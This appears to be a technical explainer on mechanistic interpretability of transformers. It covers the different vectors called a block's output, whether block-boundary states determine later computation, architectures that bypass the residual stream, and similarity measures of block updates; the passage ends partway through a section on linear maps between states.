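# Block outputs as units of analysis in transformers, and what they reveal about a block's computation

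## Transformer blocks and the three things called a block's output

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is a stack of similarly structured blocks. Each block adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running sum that passes up the stack, and the model predicts the next piece of text from the final sum. Researchers studying how a model reaches its predictions often record the vectors at the boundaries between blocks and treat them as the basic units of the computation. They assume, sometimes without saying so, that the vector at the end of a block shows what the block did.

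Any analysis starts with a choice of units, and a bad choice can undermine the rest of the work. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who studies neurons one at a time in a network that encodes information in directions spread over many neurons. Even a careful study of this kind will not get far. Whether block boundaries are a better choice depends on what one hopes to learn and which vector one has recorded, because several different vectors are called a block's output.

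### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 36 blocks, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). A text of ten tokens therefore enters Qwen3-8B's first block as ten vectors, each 4,096 numbers long. Older models also added a vector that marked each token's position. Most recent ones bring in position inside the attention computation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

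From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every block adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the parts of the model exchange information only through it. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The vector at the last position gives the prediction for the next token.

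### One complete block

A block is an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and some papers write "feed-forward network" instead. Many papers call the whole block a layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the standard design in a few lines, which come to this:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

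$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering block $l$, $a_l$ is what the attention sublayer adds, and $m_l$ is what the MLP adds.

Norm stands for normalization, which brings a vector to a standard size. The usual version today is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. As Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, RMSNorm therefore gives the same result for a vector and for the same vector doubled. An older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean first. The model normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that goes into a sublayer. It leaves the stream itself at full size and adds the sublayer's result directly to it. Because normalization comes before each sublayer, this design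 is called pre-normalization, or pre-norm.

Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The comparison gives a set of weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and a final matrix turns the average into a vector the model can add to the residual stream. In the text "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and bring over information from there. The attention output $a_l$ is the sum of these vectors over all the heads.

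The MLP applies the same calculation at each position separately, so it moves nothing between positions. A first matrix lengthens the vector (to 12,288 numbers in Qwen3-8B), a nonlinear function acts on the entries, and a second matrix returns the result to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each entry of the lengthened vector, called a neuron, as a detector for some pattern in the input. The neuron's strength determines how much of one particular vector goes into the output. Researchers have linked MLPs to the recall of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Many current models, including Llama 3, add a multiplicative gate to this calculation, but the gate does not affect the three equations.

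Because attention runs first, the MLP's input is $h_l + a_l$, so whatever attention adds can change what the MLP does. The Pythia models, which researchers often study, instead run attention and the MLP in parallel, so $m_l$ depends on $h_l$ alone, as *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes. OLMo 3 normalizes after its sublayers rather than before them, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Even so, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds it surprising how similar in structure the models remain from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4.

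A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 4,096, and at one token position

$$h = (10, 0), \quad a = (0, 3), \quad m = (0, -2).$$

With its learned constants set to one, RMSNorm turns $(10, 0)$ into about $(1.41, 0)$. The attention sublayer takes this, along with the normalized vectors from earlier positions, and returns $(0, 3)$. The running sum is now $(10, 3)$, which normalizes to about $(1.35, 0.41)$. The MLP takes this normalized vector and returns $(0, -2)$. In total, the block has added $(0, 1)$, so the residual stream after the block is $(10, 1)$.

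### What mechanistic analysis tries to find

Mechanistic interpretability, the field in which most work on block outputs takes place, examines how a language model calculates its answers, not just which inputs produce which answers. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines a mechanism as the organisation of a model's internal activations, the units they represent, or the transformations applied to them, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

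A mechanistic account of the toy block would have to explain how the second entry rose from 0 to 1. It would identify the head or heads that added 3 and the tokens they drew on, and explain what in $(10, 3)$ led the MLP to subtract 2.

### State, update and sublayer output

The block equations contain three sorts of vector that a reader might reasonably call the output of a block.

The **block state** is the residual stream just after the block, $h_{l+1}$. It includes what the block added, but also the token embedding and everything that earlier blocks added. Written out in full, it is

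$$h_{l+1} = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{l} (a_k + m_k),$$

a sum that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits further, into a separate term for every attention head. The **block update** is the part that this one block added, $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l$. The **sublayer outputs** are $a_l$ and $m_l$ taken separately.

| Vector | Formula | Value in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Block state | $h_{l+1}$ | (10, 1) |
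| Block update | $u_l = a_l + m_l$ | (0, 1) |
| Attention output | $a_l$ | (0, 3) |
| MLP output | $m_l$ | (0, −2) |

Adding the two sublayer outputs gives the update, and adding the update to $h_l$ gives the state. But the state $(10, 1)$ alone doesn't show how much the last block added, and the update $(0, 1)$ alone doesn't show how much came from attention and how much from the MLP.

The literature uses "output" for all three. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding. An output here must be an update or a sublayer output, because a sum of states would count the same material many times. But in Men, Xu and colleagues' *ShortGPT* (2024), which proposes a way to find layers that can be deleted, a layer's input and output are successive states. Csordás and colleagues call $a_l + m_l$ a layer's contribution, and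 later its output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures the same difference between states and calls it a contribution in one place and an update in another.

The meaning of "output" affects what is measured. Both Men and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues report the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between a layer's input and its "output". On the toy numbers, Men and colleagues' calculation compares $(10, 0)$ with $(10, 1)$ and gives 0.995, while Csordás and colleagues' compares $(10, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$ and gives 0.

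Papers also use "block" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues use "residual block" for attention followed by an MLP. Zhang and colleagues say that each layer consists of two blocks, and their notation table lists both $a_l$ and $m_l$ as "Block Output". *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also uses the word for either sublayer on its own. The numbering varies too. Csordás and colleagues write the state after block $l$ as $h_{l+1}$, while Barez and colleagues write it as $h_l$, so a reader who compares results for "layer 12" across papers may be off by one.

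Confusing these meanings in software can lead to wrong results. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can return a list named `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* says that this list contains the embeddings and the output of each layer. "Output" here means the block state, so a model with 36 blocks gives 37 arrays, and each update can normally be found by subtracting one array from the next. The same page warns, however, that some models apply normalization or other processing to the last hidden state before returning it. If the last array has been normalized, the final subtraction gives the wrong update. In the toy case, it would give about $(-8.59, 0.14)$ instead of $(0, 1)$.

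TransformerLens, an interpretability library, lets users record a vector at named points called hooks. Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once among the attention module's own hooks, with the older name `hook_attn_out`. These are different vectors, $(10, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$. The list of aliases in the library's *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* shows that the hook holds the attention output, and that the residual stream after attention is at `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the second normalization.

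Errors of this sort can go unnoticed. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that a new release of the Hugging Face library changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return, from a tuple (a bundle of several items) to a bare array, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that asks for the first item of the tuple gets the states for every text in a batch. Applied to the bare array, the same code gets the states for the first text only, and Python raises no error. Dumas's library has separate commands for the outputs of layers, attention and MLPs. The layer command returns the state, so a researcher who wants the update still has to subtract the layer's input.

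### Three claims about block outputs

People who analyse block outputs rely on three claims, which are easy to run together.

The **complete-state claim** is that the block states at all token positions determine everything the model computes afterwards. Qasim and colleagues formalize this as the residual Markov property. A transformer has this property at a given depth if the states at positions 1 to $t$ fully determine the next-token probabilities, however those states were produced. The claim has to include all positions because a head in a later block may still draw on earlier ones. In "The capital of France is", for example, it may use the state at "France", so the vector at "is" does not determine the prediction by itself.

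The **contribution claim** is that the size, direction or decoded content of a block's output shows what the block contributes to the model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher translates the update of block 20 at "is" into vocabulary scores and finds "Paris" at the top. On the contribution claim, this shows that block 20 helped the model answer "Paris". The same result would be weaker evidence if the researcher had translated the state instead, because "Paris" might already have been at the top before block 20 ran.

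The **mechanism claim** is that a block's output shows how the block computed it. The translated update would then have to show whether an attention head copied "Paris" from an earlier position, where a lower block had already computed it, or the MLP produced it from information about France.

Proof of the complete-state claim is not evidence for either of the other two. The state $(10, 1)$, together with the states at the other positions, can determine the rest of the calculation even if later blocks make no use of the 1. If removing the update $(0, 1)$ changes the model's answer, that is evidence about the block's contribution, but not about how attention and the MLP produced the update. A block with $a = (0, 1)$ and $m = (0, 0)$ has the same update as the toy block, in which the MLP cancels most of what attention added, so the experiment would give the same result for both.

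In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for this caution across the field. Researchers can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. They can also show that a component matters to a behaviour without learning what it does, or list what components do without learning how those functions depend on one another. Hu and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where the same gaps have caused trouble for decades. When experimenters suddenly silence a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect on song was, on its own, a poor guide to what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think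 a component performs, then work out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

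## Why researchers divide a transformer at its block boundaries

Researchers usually give three reasons for dividing a transformer at its block boundaries: the residual stream is a plain sum, nothing else connects one block to the next, and there are few blocks to examine.

### The running sum

Applying $h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$ again and again, down to the token embedding $h_0$, gives the block state as a sum with one term per block:

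$$h_{l+1} = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_l.$$

The residual stream at each token position is a sum that includes every vector earlier blocks added there, each with a weight of one. A later block can cancel an earlier update only by adding its negative.

The model computes its predictions from the sum, but a final normalization first divides the sum by a number that depends on the whole state. If the researcher holds that number fixed, each token's score splits into a part from the embedding and a part from each block. Elhage and colleagues examine the embedding's part, which they call the direct path. It passes through no block, so it can reflect only which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

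The sum describes the vectors from one run but gives no formula for $u_5$, which block 5 computed from everything below it. The terms can't be recovered from the total, so a researcher who wants them has to record them while the model runs.

### What the states at a boundary determine

Take the states entering block $l$ at positions 1 to $t$, and write $h_{l,j}$ for the one at position $j$. A head in that block computes a query at position $p$, and a key and a value at each position $j$ up to $p$:

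$$q_p = R_p W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l,p}), \quad k_j = R_j W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l,j}), \quad v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l,j}).$$

The $W$ matrices are fixed after training, and $R_j$ is a rotation that depends only on the position number, so everything on the right-hand side is either a state at the boundary or a constant. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which together with the values determine $a_l$, and $h_l + a_l$ determines $m_l$. The states entering block $l$ therefore determine the states leaving it, and the same reasoning applies to each later block. Qasim and colleagues use this to prove by induction that a pre-norm transformer has the residual Markov property at every depth.

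The argument holds only if we include the vectors at every position, because $k_j$ and $v_j$ come from position $j$, not $p$. In the toy block, the current position starts at $(10, 0)$ and attention adds $(0, 3)$, so the MLP's input is $(10, 3)$. If we change an earlier token so that the head's weighted average becomes $(0, -3)$, the MLP's input becomes $(10, -3)$, even though the current position started from the same vector. After the last block, the vector at the last position is enough on its own because no attention remains.

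Qasim and colleagues had a practical interest in the complete-state claim. When a model generates text, the software normally stores the keys and values of all past tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory. If the claim is right, the cache holds nothing that the states don't already determine. The researchers recomputed keys and values from the states in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and in every layer with full attention the results matched the stored ones bit for bit.

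They also ran a patching experiment on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model with 30 blocks. They gave it two prompts, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", and replaced all the states at one depth of the second run with those from the first. The patched run produced "Canberra", with output probabilities identical to those of the Australia run. The result was the same at all 30 depths, and at all 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This was expected, because once every state comes from the Australia run, the remaining calculation is the same as in that run. The experiment confirms that no information bypasses these states in either model.

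In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. There the recomputed values matched but the keys did not, and when Qasim and colleagues ran the model without its cache, its accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. They attribute the failure to the window's own position numbering and masking, which their recomputation left out. These are rules about positions, so the recomputation was not missing anything that a block had computed and stored outside the stream.

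The claim covers only one pass through the stack. After the model generates a token, it processes that token from the first block up, and heads in the lower blocks use keys and values computed from the lower states of earlier tokens. The states after block 20 need not determine those keys and values. A researcher who patches all the states after block 20 therefore controls the next token completely, but the tokens after it also depend on the keys and values cached from the lower blocks.

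### Where information can be lost

A block boundary is also a convenient place to divide the model because one vector per position is enough there to compute the rest of the forward pass. A cut partway through the attention calculation would have to include both the stream $h_l$ and a partial result not yet added to it.

In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) proves that whole-state information can disappear only at the two residual additions in a pre-norm block. She breaks the block into its smallest steps (normalization, queries and keys, softmax, the weighted average and so on) and checks, at every cut between them, whether two different sets of incoming states could have become indistinguishable. Before the block adds the attention output, every cut still contains $h_l$, so they could not. Between the two additions, every cut contains $h_l + a_l$, so nothing more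 can be lost there than was lost at the first addition. A model with 36 blocks therefore has at most 72 places where whole-state information can disappear.

An addition can lose information, as the toy numbers show. If the stream holds $(10, 0)$ and attention adds $(0, 3)$, the sum is $(10, 3)$. If the stream holds $(10, 3)$ and attention adds nothing, the sum is also $(10, 3)$, and no later step can recover which case it was. Steps within a sublayer discard information too, but they work on a copy, and the original is still in the stream. For example, RMSNorm drops the length of its input, and softmax gives the same weights if every score rises by the same amount.

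The theorem identifies where information may be lost, but it doesn't show that a trained model loses any. It applies equally to the boundary between attention and the MLP and the boundary between blocks, so a researcher who records only block states misses half of the places where a loss could occur. Rosario Freytes also proves that a block's input-output map does not determine its inner structure.

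### Thirty-six blocks or 350,208 neurons

The most practical reason to analyze whole blocks is that a model has few of them. Domyn Edge, an open model with 3.93 billion parameters released in October 2026, has 36. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, each block has 32 attention heads and an MLP 9,728 neurons wide.

| Unit | Number in Domyn Edge | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 36 | 630 |
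| Attention heads | 1,152 | 662,976 |
| MLP neurons | 350,208 | about 61 billion |

Suppose a researcher disables a transformer's blocks or neurons one at a time to see how each affects one answer, and each run takes a tenth of a second. Testing every block takes under four seconds, while testing every neuron takes nearly ten hours. Testing every pair takes about a minute for blocks and would take almost two centuries for neurons.

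*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the units that researchers use in experiments of this kind. It treats each unit as a mediator, a step through which an input affects an output. To measure a unit's importance, a researcher sets it to another value and records how much the output changes. With only a few dozen whole layers to test, even a slow method is practical. But testing whole layers explains little about how the model works, because a layer's output carries many features and plays many causal roles. A researcher may establish that the output contains some information without learning how the model encodes it, combines it with other information or uses it. Changing a whole layer also tends to disturb behaviour that the researcher is not studying.

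Mueller and colleagues conclude that layers have little explanatory power and work best as a starting point for finer study. Layers also suit tasks that need only a rough location, such as editing a stored fact. The same assessment applies to the outputs of whole attention and MLP sublayers, so recording $a_l$ and $m_l$ separately has the same limitation, though it is more informative than recording their sum.

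### The stream as a bottleneck

Elhage and colleagues did much to establish the residual stream as an object of study, but they chose not to analyse it directly. They expected it to be hard to interpret because it carries information between far more neurons than it has entries. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Halfway through a 50-block model, the blocks below therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries, as do the blocks above, and all communication between the two groups has to pass through that one vector. In Domyn Edge, whose stream has 2,560 entries, the first 18 blocks contain 175,104 neurons, or about 68 for every entry.

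With so little room, the model has to store many signals in the same entries. Elhage and colleagues call such vectors "bottleneck activations". They also saw hints that some components free up space. Some neurons have output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights, so they subtract the signals they detect. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and appear to do the same. A state may therefore lack a signal that an earlier block added and an intermediate block has already used.

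A researcher also can't expect any single entry of the stream, such as entry 512 of a block state, to stand for anything in particular. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before (setting aside details of normalization).

Elhage and colleagues' alternative is to study the connections between pairs of layers. Suppose an earlier layer computes some internal values $x$ and adds $W_O x$ to the stream, and a later layer begins by multiplying the stream by $W_I$. The earlier layer's contribution to that product is

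$$W_I W_O\, x.$$

The matrix $W_I W_O$ directly connects the two layers, however many blocks lie between them, and Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. If the matrix is close to zero, the later layer makes almost no use of what the earlier one added. This can easily happen because each head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and different heads can use different parts. The state at a boundary between the two layers contains all these signals together, and the virtual weights show which components the signals connect.

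They tested the approach on small transformers with one or two layers of attention and no MLPs. Such a model computes a product with one factor per layer, which they expanded into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to a prediction. A one-layer model has a direct path and one path through each head. Each head's path amounts to a table of patterns of the form "A … B, then C". For example, one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in". Most heads copied, meaning that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this.

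The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay", because it determines where to attend separately from what to predict. In two-layer models, second-layer heads used the outputs of first-layer heads. Some of these combinations, which the paper calls induction heads, let the model use patterns from earlier in the text.

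None of these findings came from looking at the vector between the layers. But they depend on simplifications that don't hold in any large model. Elhage and colleagues set aside normalization and left out MLPs, which they had found much harder to understand. They call the omission of MLPs a major weakness of the work. Virtual weights also describe only connections through the stream. If a signal passes through an MLP on the way, multiplying matrices no longer captures the connection, because the MLP is nonlinear. The study makes a good case that the stream is a poor place to look for mechanisms, but a weaker case that virtual weights would work in a model such as Domyn Edge.

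### An additive stream is not a linear one

Elhage and colleagues say the stream has a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects to this description in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, because researchers have used it to justify methods that rely on more than the fact that blocks add their outputs to the stream. These methods include the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a state from the middle of the stack, and steering, which adds a fixed vector to a state to change the model's behaviour.

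Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in. If all the sublayer outputs are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, the state of the stream is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is a linear combination of the outputs, but so is the state of a network with no residual stream, where the most recent layer has a weight of one and every earlier layer has a weight of zero. Linearity in this sense holds for any layered network, so it doesn't support any claim specific to transformers.

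What steering would need is a predictable response to a change. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the state entering block $q$, so that $h'_q = h_q + v$. If the stream were linear in the useful sense, the final state $h_L$ would shift by $v$, or by some simple function of $v$. But every block from $q$ onwards now has a different input and computes a different update. Writing $u_k(h)$ for the update that block $k$ computes from states $h$, the result is

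$$h'_L = h_L + v + \sum_{k=q}^{L-1} \bigl(u_k(h'_k) - u_k(h_k)\bigr).$$

The vector $v$ is still present, but every later block adds a correction, and the architecture does not keep these corrections small or simple. They come mainly from the MLP's nonlinear function and from normalization, but also from attention, which brings in information from other positions.

Suppose that attention in the toy block always adds $(0, 3)$, and that the MLP then subtracts 2 from the second entry if that entry is above zero and otherwise does nothing. Without intervention, the block turns $(10, 0)$ into $(10, 1)$. If we add $v = (0, -3)$ at the start, attention brings the second entry back to zero, the MLP does nothing, and the block outputs $(10, 0)$. Adding $v$ to the original output would instead give $(10, -2)$.

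Part of Hewitt's argument applies only to some transformer designs. He holds that an MLP's output is not even a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, because his formula for the MLP ends in a normalization. This is true of Domyn Edge, which normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input. A pre-norm block normalizes only the input, so its MLP's output is a linear combination of those vectors.

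The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Elhage and colleagues run an attention-only transformer once, record its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, which makes the scores a linear function of the input tokens. Hewitt discusses a complete model with nothing frozen, which is the kind that people steer.

He also concedes that adding vectors to the stream often works, at least roughly, which he finds fascinating. He guesses that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that respond to additions in an orderly way. If so, the evidence for steering or the logit lens has to come from testing those methods on trained models, not from the form of the block equations.

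### Designs in which the cut leaks or the sum fails

Everything so far assumes one residual stream, plain addition, and blocks that compute their own keys and values from the current states. Many recent open models depart from at least one of these assumptions, often to save memory. Raschka observes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that reasoning models and agents keep more and more tokens in context, which makes the size of the KV cache a main constraint. The proposition about the residual stream in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* explicitly excludes models that have several streams or share keys and values across layers.

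The examples in the table come from Raschka's gallery, except the Gemma 3n entry, which comes from *LLM internals*, a set of slides on the history of these designs.

| Design | Does the plain sum hold? | Are the states at one boundary enough? | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing a sublayer's output before adding it | Yes | Yes | OLMo 2, Domyn Edge |
| Normalizing the stream after the addition | No | Yes | NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter looped model (October 2026) |
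| Looking up tokens again above the embedding | Yes, with extra terms | No | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Sharing keys and values across layers | Yes | No | Gemma 3n (2025), Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, Mistral's trillion-parameter model (October 2026) |
| Several parallel streams | Not in general | Only with all streams | DeepSeek V4, Tencent Hy4, ERNIE 5.5 Flash |
| Attention over earlier layers' outputs | No | No | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |

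**Normalization.** It matters on which side of the addition the normalization falls. OLMo 2 has its RMSNorm after attention and after the MLP, as Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* notes, but it normalizes only the sublayer's output and then adds the result to the stream. The sum survives, provided the researcher records the output after normalization. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalized the stream itself after each addition. Taking one normalization per block for simplicity, with learned constants of one, block $l$ then produces $h_{l+1} = (h_l + u_l)/s_l$, where $s_l$ is the root mean square of the sum. Unrolling this gives the update of block $k$ a weight of

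$$\frac{1}{s_k\, s_{k+1} \cdots s_l}$$

in place of one. Each later block rescales everything that came before it, by an amount that depends on the text. NVIDIA's looped model follows a scheme of this family, normalized GPT, which keeps the stream at a fixed length. The states still determine the rest of the run, since rescaling brings in nothing from elsewhere. That particular model has a separate leak, however: it runs 20 of its blocks twice, and before each pass it feeds in the output of its first eight blocks again.

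**Token lookups.** Value embeddings are a second table of token vectors, from which an attention sublayer high in the stack adds an entry to each value:

$$v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l,j}) + E_l[x_j].$$

The token $x_j$ now enters the calculation without passing through the state. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, the two smallest Gemma 4 models, have a similar design, which gives each layer its own small vector for every token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Helix describes in a technical explainer, has a larger memory of this kind, called Engram, with 196 billion parameters. According to Introl's *DeepSeek's Engram Separates Memory from Reasoning in LLM Architecture Breakthrough*, Engram looks up short sequences of tokens, and the model's current state controls how much of the result gets through. Qasim and colleagues' patching experiment should give different results on such models, because even with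 the states from the Australia prompt in place, any later lookup would still use the words of the France prompt.

**Shared keys and values.** Gemma 4 E2B has 35 layers, but only the first 15 compute keys and values. The other 20 reuse them. In E4B, the first 24 layers compute the keys and values for all 42. A head in E2B's layer 30 therefore forms its query from the current state but takes its keys and values from states at least 15 layers below. If a researcher replaced every state after layer 20, this head would still use keys and values from the original run. Tencent Hy4 has a milder version of this problem. Its attention considers only a selection of past tokens, and some layers reuse a selection made by an earlier layer, so information about where to attend bypasses the states in between.

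Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams, four in Hy4 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Each sublayer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and distributes its output among them. In the general form, a small matrix also mixes the streams with one another at each step. Every later mixing matrix therefore acts on an early update before it reaches the top, so the update's weight is no longer one. The four streams together still determine the rest of the run, but a tool that records only one of them, or their average, misses part of the state.

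Kimi K3 lets layers attend to the outputs of earlier groups of layers, using weights that depend on the input text. No single vector at a block boundary therefore contains all the information available to later layers, because they can also access those earlier outputs individually.

It is unclear where one block ends and the next begins in Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. Its MLPs consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to a few of them. To save time, the next block can begin its attention before the model has finished combining the experts' outputs, so its attention sublayer starts from a vector that is not the finished block state.

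Researchers can make most of these cuts complete by also recording everything else that later layers use from before the cut. For a cut after layer 20 of Gemma 4 E2B, they need to record the states at all positions, the keys and values from the first 15 layers, and the tokens.

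## Measuring a block by the size and direction of its update

Once a researcher has recorded the states before and after a block, they can measure how far the block moved the vector, and in which direction. The calculation takes a few lines of code and no training, so people often try it first. But different ways of doing it can give opposite impressions of the same block.

### The usual measures

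Csordás and colleagues divide the length of the update by the length of the stream it joins, and also take the cosine between the two:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}, \qquad c_l = \cos(a_l + m_l,\; h_l).$$

They do the same for each sublayer, comparing $a_l$ with $h_l$ and $m_l$ with $h_l + a_l$. They interpret a positive cosine as strengthening features already in the stream, a negative one as erasing them, and one near zero as writing something new.

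Men and colleagues compare the two states instead. Their Block Influence score is

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(h_l,\; h_{l+1})\bigr],$$

where the average runs over tokens and texts. A low score means that the block hardly turned the vector, which they take as a sign that the block matters little. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same cosine and gives a reason to prefer it to simpler comparisons. Dot products between neighbouring states come out higher in deep layers, and Euclidean distances come out smaller in early ones, so either measure would partly rank layers by their depth.

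In the toy block, the stream starts at $(10, 0)$, attention adds $(0, 3)$ and the MLP adds $(0, -2)$.

| Measure | Attention | MLP | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the stream | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with the stream | 0 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Cosine between input and output state | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.995 |

The block's Block Influence score is only 0.005, even though everything it added to the residual stream is new. The block as a whole also appears to do less than either of its sublayers, because the MLP cancels most of what attention added.

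The cosine between states combines the other two quantities:

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + r_l c_l}{\sqrt{1 + 2 r_l c_l + r_l^2}}.$$

When the update is at right angles to the stream, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r_l^2}$, so an update a third as long as the stream still gives 0.95. When the update points the same way as the stream, the cosine is 1 whatever the update's length. A block that added $(10, 0)$ to the toy stream would double it and still have a Block Influence of zero. The next sublayer's input would be unchanged, since RMSNorm discards length, but every later update would turn the stream only about half as far.

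### High similarity before any training

Men and colleagues show why neighbouring states in a pre-norm transformer should be similar. Each sublayer reads a normalized input, so at random initialization its output has about the same length at every depth, while the length of the residual stream grows roughly with the square root of depth. If every block added an orthogonal vector of the same length, the cosine between the 50th and 51st states would be $\sqrt{50/51}$, or 0.99. Training could offset this by giving later blocks larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models train with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

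Men and colleagues conclude that deep blocks may do little. The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, because it would hold even if every block wrote something entirely different.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out what a model with such varied blocks would look like. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of texts and runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical up to rotation and scale. They combine the similarities into one number for a model with $L$ layers. With $s_{ij}$ for the CKA between states $i$ and $j$, it comes to

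$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}},$$

which is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. It equals $L$ if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Now suppose that each block adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others. The CKA between states $i$ and $j$, with $i$ the lower, is then $i/j$, and the formula gives $2L/(L+1)$. This is below 2 at any depth. A model with 64 completely different updates would score 1.97.

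Sixteen real models with 6 to 64 layers scored between 1.08 and 2.30. For nine of them, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ differed by at most 0.018 between the trained model and a copy with random weights. High similarity between states is therefore weak evidence of what the blocks learned in training.

Some of the redundancy is real, though. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below $2L/(L+1)$, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to similarity between updates. In the six models where they compared updates directly, neighbouring updates had a CKA of 0.60 to 0.85. Updates were also shorter relative to the resulting state in deeper models, averaging 0.54 of its length in the 12-layer Pythia-160M and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B.

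They also trained small 12-layer transformers that multiplied the residual stream by a constant before each addition. At 0.75, the states stayed about as similar as in the ordinary design. At 0.5 and below, they became clearly distinct, but the models learned nothing beyond how often each character occurs.

### Nearly linear maps from one state to the next

A cosine compares each vector only with itself a block later. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, allow for any linear change. They collect the states before and after a block for many tokens, centre them, scale each collection to length one, and find the matrix that best predicts the second collection, $\tilde Y$, from the first, $\tilde X$:

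$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2.$$

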